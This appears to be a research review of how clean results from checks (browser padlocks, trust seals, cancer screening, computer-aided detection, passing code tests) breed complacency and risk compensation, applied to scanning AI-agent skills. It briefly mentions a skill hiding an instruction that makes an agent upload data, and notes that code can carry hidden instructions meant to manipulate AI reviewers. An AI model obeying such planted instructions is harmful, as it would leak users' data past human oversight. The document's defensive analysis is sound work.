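Research on websites provides evidence about pass marks, which are explicit signs of approval shown to the user. For years, browsers displayed a padlock beside the address of any site that used HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. The padlock meant that outsiders could not read or alter the data in transit, and that the site had a valid certificate for its address. It did not mean that whoever ran the site was trustworthy, because a criminal who registers an address resembling a bank's can also get a valid certificate for it.

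Many users nevertheless took the padlock to mean that the site was trustworthy. In Google's research from 2021, only 11% of participants correctly understood what it meant. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords, used HTTPS encryption and therefore had a padlock. Most honest sites had one too, so the padlock barely changed the odds that a site was honest. Google announced in 2023, in *An Update on the Lock Icon*, that it would replace the padlock in its Chrome browser with a neutral settings icon. Encryption had become so normal that Google saw no more need to advertise it, but Chrome continued to warn users about sites without it.

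The padlock correctly indicated an encrypted connection even on a phishing site, but a trust seal can be worse than uninformative. TRUSTe was the best-known of several organisations that let websites display a seal if they met their standards, for example on privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman used a database of website safety to compare certified and uncertified sites. Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, which might both want seals more and have more ways to misbehave.

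Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which the people an offer is least meant for are the most likely to accept it. A dubious site gains more from a seal than a well-known shop, which customers already trust. Suppose there are 900 honest sites and 100 dishonest ones, and that 5% of the honest sites and 10% of the dishonest ones apply for a seal. If the certifier accepts them all, 10 of the 55 sites with a seal are dishonest. That is 18%, compared with 9.5% of the sites without one, so a customer who prefers sites with a seal nearly doubles the risk of choosing a dishonest one.

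Strict checks can reverse this. If the certifier in the example turned away eight of the ten dishonest applicants, only 2 of the 47 sites with a seal would be dishonest, about 4%. Edelman found some support for this in BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, which seemed to be a mildly positive sign. AI tools would face the same danger if publishers of malicious skills were more eager than others to display a clean scan and the scanner rarely caught them.

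### Negative results in medicine

Medical screening is closer to a scan, because the patient knows about the test and receives a result. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* (Barnett, Weller and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 26 people in Scotland and England who were diagnosed with bowel cancer within two years of a negative screening test for hidden blood in their stool. In the pilot programmes for this screening, between 30% and 50% of bowel cancers among screened people were found between tests. Some had developed since the last test, and the test had missed others.

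The participants read the negative result as an "all clear", and some spoke of having "passed". None questioned its reliability when the letter came. Yet the screening materials advised people to see a doctor if they had symptoms, and some participants remembered this. One man said the letter had been clear about symptoms, but the result made more of an impression on him. He said he had taken comfort from each negative result, and in hindsight he called it false reassurance.

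When symptoms began, many participants put them down to age, haemorrhoids or a stomach bug. They did not suspect cancer, so they never thought of their screening test. Some of those who did think of it took their symptoms less seriously as a result. One woman reasoned that "if there was anything wrong it would show up in the screening" and concluded that she had only a small tear. Some said the test result had contributed to a delay in seeing a doctor, usually alongside other reasons, such as a family holiday.

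Barnett and colleagues interviewed only people who turned out to have cancer, and who were recalling decisions they may have regretted. The interviews therefore show how someone can conclude from a negative letter that "it can't be cancer", but not how many people with a negative result do so.

In *Neutral, Negative, or Negligible?*, Stuttgen, Pacyna and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,442 people with colon polyps, high blood lipids or both who had received negative genetic screening results by post. A negative result means that the test found no genetic variant that calls for medical action. The person's risk of disease may still be average or higher, because the test cannot detect every harmful variant and much of the risk has other causes.

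Most people did not change their view of their own risk, but 29.2% lowered their estimate for colon cancer and 25.7% for heart disease, while only about 3% raised either one. The change was marked among people with a history of polyps. In this group, 38.0% said that before the result they would have put their colon cancer risk above the general population's, and 14.9% put it there afterwards, although they still had that history. Neither education nor health literacy predicted who would lower their estimate, so any mistake was not confined to people who struggle with medical information.

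Lowering a risk estimate after such a result was not always a mistake, since ruling out some harmful variants slightly reduces a person's likely risk. The survey offered only three answers (above, the same as or below the general population), so it could not show whether people had lowered their estimates too much. Participants also gave their "before" estimates after they knew the result, which may have distorted those estimates, and the study had no comparison group. Stuttgen and colleagues did not measure whether anyone changed their habits. A misreading could also reach people who had never taken the test, since 78.7% of those who lowered their colon cancer estimate had told relatives about the result or planned to, compared with 70.6% of the others.

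Experts can also err in the opposite direction. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied computer-aided detection, in which software marks signs of cancer on a breast scan. Radiologists and non-professionals estimated the probability of cancer without seeing the scan. They received the software's verdict, its detection rate and false alarm rate, and the base rate, meaning how common cancer was among the patients.

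After a negative verdict, the probability of cancer is usually very low. If 0.5% of patients have cancer and the software detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, a patient with a negative verdict has about a 0.1% probability of cancer. Both groups overestimated the probability after positive and negative verdicts alike. Neglect of the base rate, a well-known error in such tasks, did not fully explain this. The non-professionals also wanted to call back many patients whose actual probability of cancer was at or near zero.

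A negative result reassured these participants too little, whereas it reassured some of the bowel patients too much. One likely reason is that the bowel patients got a letter with good news about themselves, while these participants were given percentages about a stranger and asked to make an estimate. The experiment also left out the image. Radiologists have the image in front of them at work, and the worry is that they miss cancers there when the software marks nothing.

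### From "nothing was found" to "it is safe"

"Nothing was found" describes the result of a search. It justifies the conclusion that something was checked and is safe only if the tool examined that thing, would probably have detected a problem, and was looking for the kind of problem the user cares about. People can wrongly assume that any of these conditions was met. An unstamped headline may never have been checked. The bowel test examined the patient's sample, but it often misses cancer. The browser checked the connection reliably, but users wanted to know whether they could trust the site's owner.

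A remedy for one of these errors may not correct the others. The "TRUE" stamp worked because it let readers see which headlines nobody had checked. A skill catalogue could do the same by marking the skills it has not scanned. But a user could still interpret "scanned, no findings" the way the bowel patients interpreted their letter, which is one reason researchers have tested other wordings for negative results.

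## What happens to human checking when the tool raises no alarm

People can know that a scanner misses things and still read less carefully once it has found nothing. The team that wants to install the table-summarising skill has a colleague read the files to catch what the scanner missed. If that colleague skims every skill with a clean result, the team is relying mostly on the scanner, whatever its written procedure requires. Researchers have looked for this loss of attention in hospital staff, students and programmers. Their most useful experiments include cases in which the tool missed a real problem, because only those show what people overlook when they check less carefully.

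### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two ways of trusting a warning system, compliance and reliance. Meyer's example is a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A pilot complies with the system by acting when the warning appears, and relies on it by not looking for ice as long as there is no warning. Someone who installs a skill without reading it because the scan was clean is relying on the scanner in this sense.

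In Meyer's analysis, compliance with alarms should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on silence should depend on how often silence is right. But in experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, false alarms made people respond less to the automated system's alarms and also rely less on its silence. When the system missed problems, people relied less on its silence but responded to its alarms as before.

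In those experiments, the system made only one of the two kinds of error. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested systems that made both. They asked 60 students to decide whether blurred grids of nine digits, each shown for two seconds, contained a 3. Before each grid, a red or green light showed the computer's verdict. In two of the four groups, the green light was right 90% of the time, but the red light was right 95% of the time in the first group and 75% in the second. Students relied on the green light in the first group but ignored it in the second, although it was equally accurate in both.

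The students in this experiment relied on the lights too little, and all four groups would have done better by simply following them. But the students learned after every grid whether they had been right, and half of the grids contained a 3. Someone who installs skills rarely finds out that a clean result was wrong, and malicious skills are much less common than 3s were in the grids.

If the pattern holds for scanners, people who see many false alarms may keep reading the skills a scanner passes. Cisco's scanner flagged 55% of harmless skills in one of the tests described earlier. A new version with fewer false alarms could lead its users to stop reading the skills it passes, even if it missed just as many malicious ones. Nobody has tested this with scanners, and the evidence from hospitals doesn't fully support it.

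### Why experience and training do not solve the problem

Automation complacency is the looser checking that a tool can encourage. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that it mostly occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Both experts and beginners showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. In automation bias, people follow wrong advice from a system or fail to act because the system did not alert them. The review similarly found that training and instructions did not prevent this bias, and that it affected teams as well as individuals.

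Limited attention could help explain these findings. A reviewer with ten skills to check has to divide their time among them, and skimming the ones with clean results looks like the safest way to save some. Nearly all of those skills are harmless, so skimming them almost never has visible consequences. Each day without a problem gives the reviewer another reason to skim, and experts have had more such days than beginners. Training can teach reviewers that the scanner misses things, but it does not give them more time or change how rarely they see skimming cause a problem.

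In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one regular AI user described this process: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Programmers may also be getting busier in the way that encourages complacency. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that code written with AI had increased the number and size of the changes they had to review.

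A clean result can justify checking less carefully. To find out whether people cut back too much, researchers need to compare how often reviewers with and without the tool catch problems that the tool missed.

### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Computer-aided detection software marks possible signs of cancer on breast scans. In a British trial, 50 film readers (radiologists, radiographers and breast clinicians) each judged 180 cases, once with the software's marks and once without. The marks had no significant effect on the readers' average accuracy. However, the software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how people respond when it misses one.

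For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It had placed no marks on nine of these and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty readers from the earlier trial reviewed the cases with the marks printed on paper and decided whether to recall each patient for further tests.

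They recalled only 52% of the patients with cancer, far below the 76% that readers using the software had achieved in the earlier trial. The researchers could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cases were hard, so they gave the same 60 cases to 19 other readers, who worked without the software and recalled 68%. The table shows the share of correct decisions for each kind of case, meaning recall for patients with cancer and no recall for healthy ones.

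| Kind of case | Correct with the software | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

Six experienced readers then re-examined the cancers, knowing where each one was. Based on their judgements, Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on the films. Excluding those six, readers recalled 61% of cancers with the software and 73% without it. For cancers with no marks, the figures were 33% and 54%. That last comparison rests on nearly 200 decisions but only five cancers.

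The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Twelve of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Even on cancers the software marked correctly, where the marks should have helped, the readers with the software did nine percentage points worse, although this difference was not statistically significant. If those nine points reflect a general difference between the groups, the missing marks could account for about 12 of the 21 points on unmarked cancers. The missing marks probably explain some of the gap, but perhaps not all.

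The set of cases was also unusual. The software missed two-thirds of the cancers, compared with about 30% in the earlier trial, and nobody told the readers this. Each 60-case set in that trial had one or two unmarked cancers and six to 11 unmarked healthy cases, so cancers made up at most a quarter of the unmarked cases. In the new set, they made up nine of 27, or a third. The readers had learned to rely on the absence of marks when it was a better sign that a case was healthy.

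Some readers took the change for an improvement, although the software was missing more cancers. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, five said the marks had been more useful than in the earlier trial because there were fewer distracting ones. Users of a skill scanner could make the same mistake after attackers switch to methods it does not recognise, since the first thing they would notice is fewer alerts.

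### Less searching, or a second opinion

Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the missed cancers, and both may be true. Readers may have searched less thoroughly when there were no marks, and so never seen the cancer. Or they may have seen something suspicious, noticed that the software had not marked it, and decided that it was harmless. In the second case, they would have been using the absence of a mark as a diagnosis, although the software's designers meant the marks only to draw attention to places on the film.

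The same could happen with the table-summarising skill. A reviewer who skims may miss the sentence that tells the agent to upload the table. A more careful reviewer may read the sentence, wonder about it, and then accept that the upload is for validation because the scanner reported nothing. Urging the second reviewer to read more carefully would not help.

Alberdi and colleagues add that relying on the absence of marks may have been rational, because the software marked most healthy cases too, which made an unmarked film informative. This fits poorly with the experiment on blurred digits, in which frequent false alarms stopped students from relying on the green light. The results may differ because the students saw a light before every image, while unmarked films were uncommon in the earlier trial and may have stood out.

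Skill did not protect film readers from the software's harmful effect, which may have been largest for the best readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the original trial, in which every reader had judged every case with and without the software. For the 44 readers who were less able to tell cancers from healthy cases, the software raised the detection rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six best readers, it lowered the detection rate on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

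The trial's average did not show this because the gain covered many more decisions than the loss. A gain of 1.6 points over 1,980 decisions is about 32 more correct recalls, while a loss of 14.5 points over 90 decisions is about 13 fewer. But hospitals most need their best readers for the difficult cancers, most of which the software had missed. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis that sorted readers and cases after the fact. People selected for an excellent performance tend to do worse the next time by chance alone. Povyakalo and colleagues did not think this had significantly influenced their results, but it is hard to rule out with six readers.

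### Code that passes the automatic checks

Dissanayake and colleagues studied a situation much closer to a clean scan. In their main experiment, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits code. They had to run automatic checks on each solution and pass them before handing it in. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

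The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect, one that passed the checks, in the remaining two. One recording was lost, which left 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect.

In 43 of the 71 cases, the programmer handed in code that still had the defect. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had not noticed anything wrong, though in four cases they had recognised the defect and failed to fix it.

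In 65 of the 71 attempts, the programmer did some further checking after the pass, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. One task was to calculate a member's balance from charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily show this. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. In 35 attempts across all the tasks, programmers produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but they misread it in five of them.

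Counting how often people check is therefore a poor way to measure complacency. Time spent on the task was a better measure. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they did not, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. One participant ran the tests and the automatic checks and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

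A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the checks had failed on the task immediately before, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between. The 11 attempts came from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others. The difference remained statistically significant after adjustment for difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. Overall, programmers resolved about four in ten silent defects whether or not they had already seen a failure.

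More skilled programmers resolved a larger share of their silent defects. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, the 23 intermediate ones 39% and the six beginners 17%. This is consistent with the finding about the best film readers, which concerned how much worse they did with the software than without it.

The experiment cannot show whether passing checks made the programmers miss more defects, or how many more, because all of them had the checks. Researchers would have to give the same code to another group without checks to measure this. The share of defects the programmers resolved ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Some participants also said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would look harder at serious work. The experiment does show that people warned about the checks'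 limited coverage can do some extra checking and still be confident in defective code.

### Reviewing code after an AI has reviewed it

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, did include a comparison group. They planted problems in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. A third of the reviews started without an earlier review, and another third started from one by GPT-4, then a leading language model. The last third started from a review that listed every planted problem and that the developers believed an AI had written.

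Developers who worked alone found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from GPT-4's review also found 50%, even though GPT-4 had already listed 42% on average. They added few of the problems GPT-4 had missed and mostly commented on the same lines of code as GPT-4. They reported more problems in total, but the additional ones were minor.

If GPT-4's 42% had been a random selection of the problems, and the developers had still found half of the rest, together they would have found 71%. By that measure, the developers offset 100% of the benefit of GPT-4's review by searching less themselves. The true offset is probably somewhat lower, since people and AI tend to notice the same obvious problems. The best estimate is that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the chance of finding a problem, but the experiment was small, and its data are compatible with anything from halving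 the odds to doubling them.

GPT-4 always found something to comment on, so no developer in this experiment saw a clean result, but it left parts of the program unmentioned. Developers may have assumed those parts were safe, or the comments may have drawn their attention elsewhere. Confidence ratings were similar with and without the AI's review, which does not support the idea that developers felt reassured.

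AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the best reviewer found 71.9% of known bugs in public software projects within its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

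A better tool changes how many extra bugs a reviewer misses by being complacent. The table compares two reviewers in an example with 100 bugs. One would find half the bugs without the tool, and half of whatever the tool misses when using it. The other looks only where the tool reports a bug.

| Bugs the tool finds | Found with an attentive reviewer | Found with a reviewer who only follows the tool |
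|---|---|---|
| None (no tool) | 50 | not applicable |
| 42 | 71 | 42 |
| 72 | 86 | 72 |

The complacent reviewer finds fewer bugs with the weaker tool than someone without a tool, but more with the stronger one. In general, a fully complacent reviewer does worse with a tool only if it finds fewer bugs than that person would have found alone. Complacency still doubles the number of bugs that get past both the stronger tool and its reviewer, from 14 to 28. The calculation also assumes that bugs are accidental. If an attacker has already made sure that the tool doesn't flag the code, only the reviewer can catch the bug.

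If people add so little to a good tool, a company might prefer to drop human review. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should take over. It concedes that a human reviewer who is unsure will usually say so, while a language model may silently approve. To address this, it proposes that several agents, possibly based on different models, review each change and that all of them must agree. A second AI reviewer with different weaknesses could well catch more than a person who only skims. But the paper acknowledges that a model reviewing code from its own model family may miss the kinds of error that family tends to make. Attackers can also hide instructions in the code to manipulate the AI reviewer, and there is no complete defence against this yet.

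### Reviewing before the tool gives its verdict

Reviewers cannot rely on a clean result they have not seen. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, similarly propose that people record their own judgement before they see an AI agent's recommendation. They expect this to prevent anchoring on the agent's answer, and it would leave a record for later analysis. Neither group tested the idea.

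The mammography study suggests that an instruction to look first is not enough. Its readers were supposed to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's marks, but they still missed the unmarked cancers. Because they did not have to write anything down first, a reader could notice a suspicious spot, see that it had no mark, and dismiss it without leaving a record. For the team with the skill, the reviewer should record every suspicious instruction before opening the scan report, and give a reason for dropping any of them afterwards. Even then, a reviewer who knows that a scan will follow may read less carefully the first time.

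A drawback is that someone has to read everything, so the tool saves no reading time, but this loss may be smaller than it sounds. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from an AI review took about as long as those who worked alone, even when the review listed every planted problem, because they had to check each comment against the code.

Developers may still resist the change. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar try two versions of an AI assistant. One presented its review at the start, and the other only answered questions, partly to keep developers from depending on its hints. The developers generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Yang, He and colleagues, however, found that AI reviewers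 were less effective on large changes.

### Planting faults to test the reviewers

Airports use software to keep baggage screeners alert. It inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, then tells screeners whether they caught the fakes. A company could do the same by adding a harmless imitation of a malicious instruction to a skill before someone reviews it. The scanner must pass the altered skill first, or the exercise will test only whether reviewers respond to alarms.

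Mitchell and colleagues recommend testing people who supervise AI agents with planted errors, which they call canaries. A missed canary could signal that the supervisor needs a break, a change of task or more training. This proposal is also untested, but *Looks Fine to Me* provides indirect evidence for it. After the first three tasks, the programmers saw which of their solutions had failed. They resolved 28% of the silent defects in that round and 51% in the next. They did not check more often, but they recognised more of the defects they encountered. One said they began to suspect a trap after a solution they had thought was good failed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice might explain part of the improvement.

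Planted faults may also work by changing what people expect. Alberdi and colleagues saw signs that film readers adjust to how many cancers they expect and how many they expect the computer to miss. A reviewer who finds a planted fault every week has a reason to keep looking, while real malicious skills are too rare to provide one. But if alertness fades as quickly as the 9% figure suggests, even a weekly fault would be too infrequent.

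The method has several drawbacks. Reviewers spend time on fake problems, and someone has to remove every fake before the skill goes into use. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring of this kind is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. If scores have consequences, reviewers may learn to spot the fakes instead of real problems. A score based on only a few planted faults is also imprecise. By the calculation for tests without failures, a reviewer who catches ten out of ten planted faults could still be missing 26% of such faults.

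### Compulsory review of a random sample

A company that cannot review every skill thoroughly could pick a random sample of those the scanner did not flag and have someone who has not seen the scan report review them in full. Reviewers would then read a few skills closely instead of skimming all of them. The reviews would also give the company its own estimate of how often the scanner misses something in the skills it installs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a related measure, in which reviewers re-examine past decisions, but they present no evidence on how well it works.

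The main weakness is that a small sample will often contain no malicious skills. Suppose 1.2% of skills with a clean result are malicious, as in the earlier example with the 80% scanner, and a company reviews 50 out of 1,000. Even a perfect reviewer has only a 45% chance of finding a malicious one. At one day per skill, the review would take 50 working days and would probably find nothing. By the rule of three, finding nothing in 50 skills is compatible with a malicious rate of up to 6%, which is higher than the 5% rate before any scan.

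Random review also does little to improve the checking of the other 950 skills. A reviewer who knows that a skill is in the sample will read it with unusual care, and may keep skimming the rest. Planted faults could address this if the company added them to ordinary reviews too, so that reviewers could not tell which skills were being used to test them. The company could require a full reading every time for skills that handle customer records, and use the random sample only for the rest.

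## Whether people take more risk when they feel protected

A reviewer who skims a skill after a clean scan is doing less of a tedious job. The rest of the team may also take more risk with its agents, for example by installing 50 skills instead of ten, giving them access to the full customer database, or switching off isolation. Economists and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how much more risk people take when they feel protected, and whether it can cancel the whole benefit of the protection. Their evidence comes mostly from road safety and health care, so it applies to clean scans only by analogy.

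### Safety as something to trade

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the safety equipment that US regulators had required in new cars since the 1960s, such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. He analysed accident data from 1947 to 1972 and concluded that the equipment had not reduced the road death rate, that some of the harm had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that accidents that damaged property had become more common.

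Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, explains the economic model behind this conclusion. Drivers want both safety and what Peltzman called driving intensity, which includes speed, thrills and recklessness. Equipment that makes a crash easier to survive means drivers give up less safety for the same intensity, so a rational driver chooses more of it.

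Suppose a driver would pay $10 to eliminate the risk of a journey. Driving faster would add $3 of risk and save $2 worth of time, so the driver goes slowly. A seat belt then halves the risk at any speed. Driving faster now adds only $1.50 of risk, so the driver speeds up. The risk falls from $10 to $6.50 instead of $5, which means the extra speed offsets 30% of the reduction the belt would have brought. The driver is still safer than before and also arrives sooner. Pedestrians are worse off, because they face faster cars and the belt doesn't protect them.

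With other numbers, the offset could be trivial or total, and the model does not predict which. Peltzman found a total offset in the accident data, but that finding has not held up. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of how HIV researchers use the idea of risk compensation, says his results have since been proved wrong. Vrolix reports that Crandall and Graham repeated the analysis in 1984 with data up to 1981 and more explanatory factors, such as the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They found signs of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

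The model also assumes that drivers know how much their equipment helps. Driving much faster might save $4 of time but add $12 of risk without a belt. With the belt it would add $6, so it still wouldn't be worth it. A driver who believes that the belt removes 90% of the risk will count only $1.20 and speed up. The actual risk is then $11, higher than it was without the belt. False reassurance can therefore raise the offset from partial to more than 100%.

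### A target level of risk

Gerald Wilde, a professor at Queen's University in Canada, went further than Peltzman's model with his theory of risk homeostasis, under which the offset is practically complete in the long run. In this theory, people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at a preferred level, which Wilde calls the target, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the target depends on the benefits and disadvantages that people see in safe and unsafe behaviour. The driver with the new seat belt would keep speeding up until the risk was back at $10.

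If Wilde is right, no scanner can make a company safer for long, however high its detection rate. The company would respond to a better scanner by adding more skills, granting wider permissions or reviewing less. To stay safer, it would have to lower its target level of risk. For drivers, Wilde suggests rewarding safe behaviour and crash-free periods, and penalising unsafe behaviour and crashes.

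Supporters of risk compensation theory often cite Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Drivers felt less safe and drove more carefully, and deaths and injuries fell sharply. Within a year, accident rates had returned to their earlier level. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people are careful in an unfamiliar situation and relax as they get used to it.

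Risk homeostasis theory is hard to test because nobody can measure the target level of risk separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If deaths fall after a new safety rule, a supporter can always say that the rule must have lowered the target. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, also list three ways people can compensate: they can behave differently in the same situation, switch to another way of doing things, or avoid the risk altogether. A study that finds no compensation of one kind does not rule out the other two. Hoyes and colleagues acknowledged that this three-way version had little empirical support and that earlier findings on the theory sometimes contradicted one another.

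Where researchers have been able to estimate it, extra risk-taking has usually offset less than the full benefit of the protection. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports the effect in its title but describes the compensation as "at best partial". Seat belt laws, discussed below, provide stronger evidence against a complete offset.

### When people are likely to compensate

In a 2000 lecture to injury researchers, James Hedlund reviewed the debate and proposed four conditions that make compensation likely. People must notice the measure, be affected by it, have a motive to change their behavior, and be free to change it. The table applies these conditions to a clean scan and to anti-lock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard.

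| Condition | Anti-lock brakes | Clean scan of a skill |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the measure | The driver can feel them working | Yes if the product displays a pass, less so if the scan runs in the background |
| It affects them | Stopping and steering become easier | The team feels safer or sees less need to read |
| They have a motive to change | Driving faster saves time | Reading files and isolating skills takes time |
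| They are free to change | Police rarely enforce rules such as following distance | Depends on who controls review, permissions and isolation |

A developer who works alone and sees a green "safe" label meets all four of Hedlund's conditions. An employee whose security department enforces isolation on every machine meets the first three, but cannot drop that safeguard. The employee may still be free to skim the files, though. It is therefore plausible, but untested, that people will cut back on reading sooner than on isolation, at least in companies that control isolation centrally.

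A driver with better brakes learns within seconds how much better the car stops on a wet road. A team gets no such feedback from a clean scan, because a harmless skill and a malicious one that the scanner missed can look the same for months. This might weaken risk compensation, since the team can't feel the added safety. It also means that a team that has compensated too much won't find out until something goes wrong.

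Vrolix describes a longer list of conditions from the Norwegian researchers Bjørnskau, Amundsen and Elvik. One is that people relax more readily if they were already taking extra care because of the danger. Drivers who slowed down for a narrow road will speed up once it is wider. A team that reads every skill line by line could become much less careful after a clean scan. A team that has never read a skill can't read any less, so it gains from a scanner unless it starts to use more skills or riskier ones.

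Another condition on the list is that measures that prevent accidents provoke more compensation than those that only make them less severe. On the road between Oslo and its airport, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front at a distance of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. The researchers concluded that drivers compensate more for such brakes than for airbags, which work only in a crash. The evidence on airbags is mixed, though. In American insurance data, injury claims for models that had just gained an airbag rose in two of the four periods studied and did not change in the other two.

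### Taxis with better brakes

Aschenbrenner and Biehl used anti-lock brakes to test Wilde's theory directly. The theory predicted that the brakes would not reduce accidents. According to *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they chose anti-lock brakes because few cars had them yet and tests had shown clear advantages. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes, collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

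Taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than taxis without them, although the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers with anti-lock brakes went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of data, the two groups had similar accident rates, but the taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

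Because drivers were assigned to cars by chance, this is better evidence than a comparison of people who chose their own equipment. But finding no fall in accidents shows that changes in driving completely offset the benefit of the brakes only if the brakes would otherwise have prevented a good number of accidents. The driving style does suggest that drivers offset some of the benefit. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six mechanisms, including inattention from feeling safer and overestimating safety in certain conditions. Those two are closer to complacency and false reassurance than to deliberately trading safety for speed.

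Evans and Gerrish later compared two-vehicle collisions in five American states. On wet roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car in front, but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops quickly gives the driver behind less time to react, so the second figure could arise without any driver becoming careless. On dry roads, though, cars with anti-lock brakes were 23% more likely to hit a moving car in front, which suggests that their drivers left shorter gaps or drove faster.

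A disappointing accident rate can have causes other than risk-taking. Some drivers may have been unable to use the brakes properly. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew about the system. One explanation it considered was that younger men are physically better able to use it. The Munich result also does not hold for every kind of crash. Longer-term American data show almost no net effect on fatal crashes, but 6% fewer passenger cars involved in non-fatal ones.

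Studies of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, show that people can lose protection without choosing to take more risk. In one test that Vrolix describes, 12 people drove no faster or closer with the system than without it, but four of them hit the car in front when the system failed. Measuring only speed and distance would have shown no compensation in this test. In another, drivers knew the system's limitations but still reacted too late to a stationary queue, which it could not detect. Similarly, a scanner that looks only for malicious faults in a skill would not cover accidental ones.

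### Seat belts

Seat belts reduce the chance that a driver or front-seat passenger dies in a crash by 40–50%. When countries made them compulsory, deaths did not fall as much as some had expected, and many researchers suspected that belted drivers were taking more risks. If so, people outside the car should have been harmed more often.

Harvey and Durbin examined monthly casualty figures for Great Britain, which introduced its seat belt law in January 1983. They found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while pedestrian deaths rose by 7.8% and cyclist deaths by 13.4%. They did not rule out other causes for these changes. The percentages cannot be added to give a net effect, because that depends on the size of each group.

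Using data from the 50 American states from 1975 to 1987, Evans and Graham estimated that belt laws reduced deaths among car occupants by about 8%. Because this matched what engineers had predicted, they rejected Wilde's theory. They also found some support for the weaker claim. In states where police could enforce the law only after stopping a driver for something else, deaths rose by 3.4% among motorcyclists, 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists.

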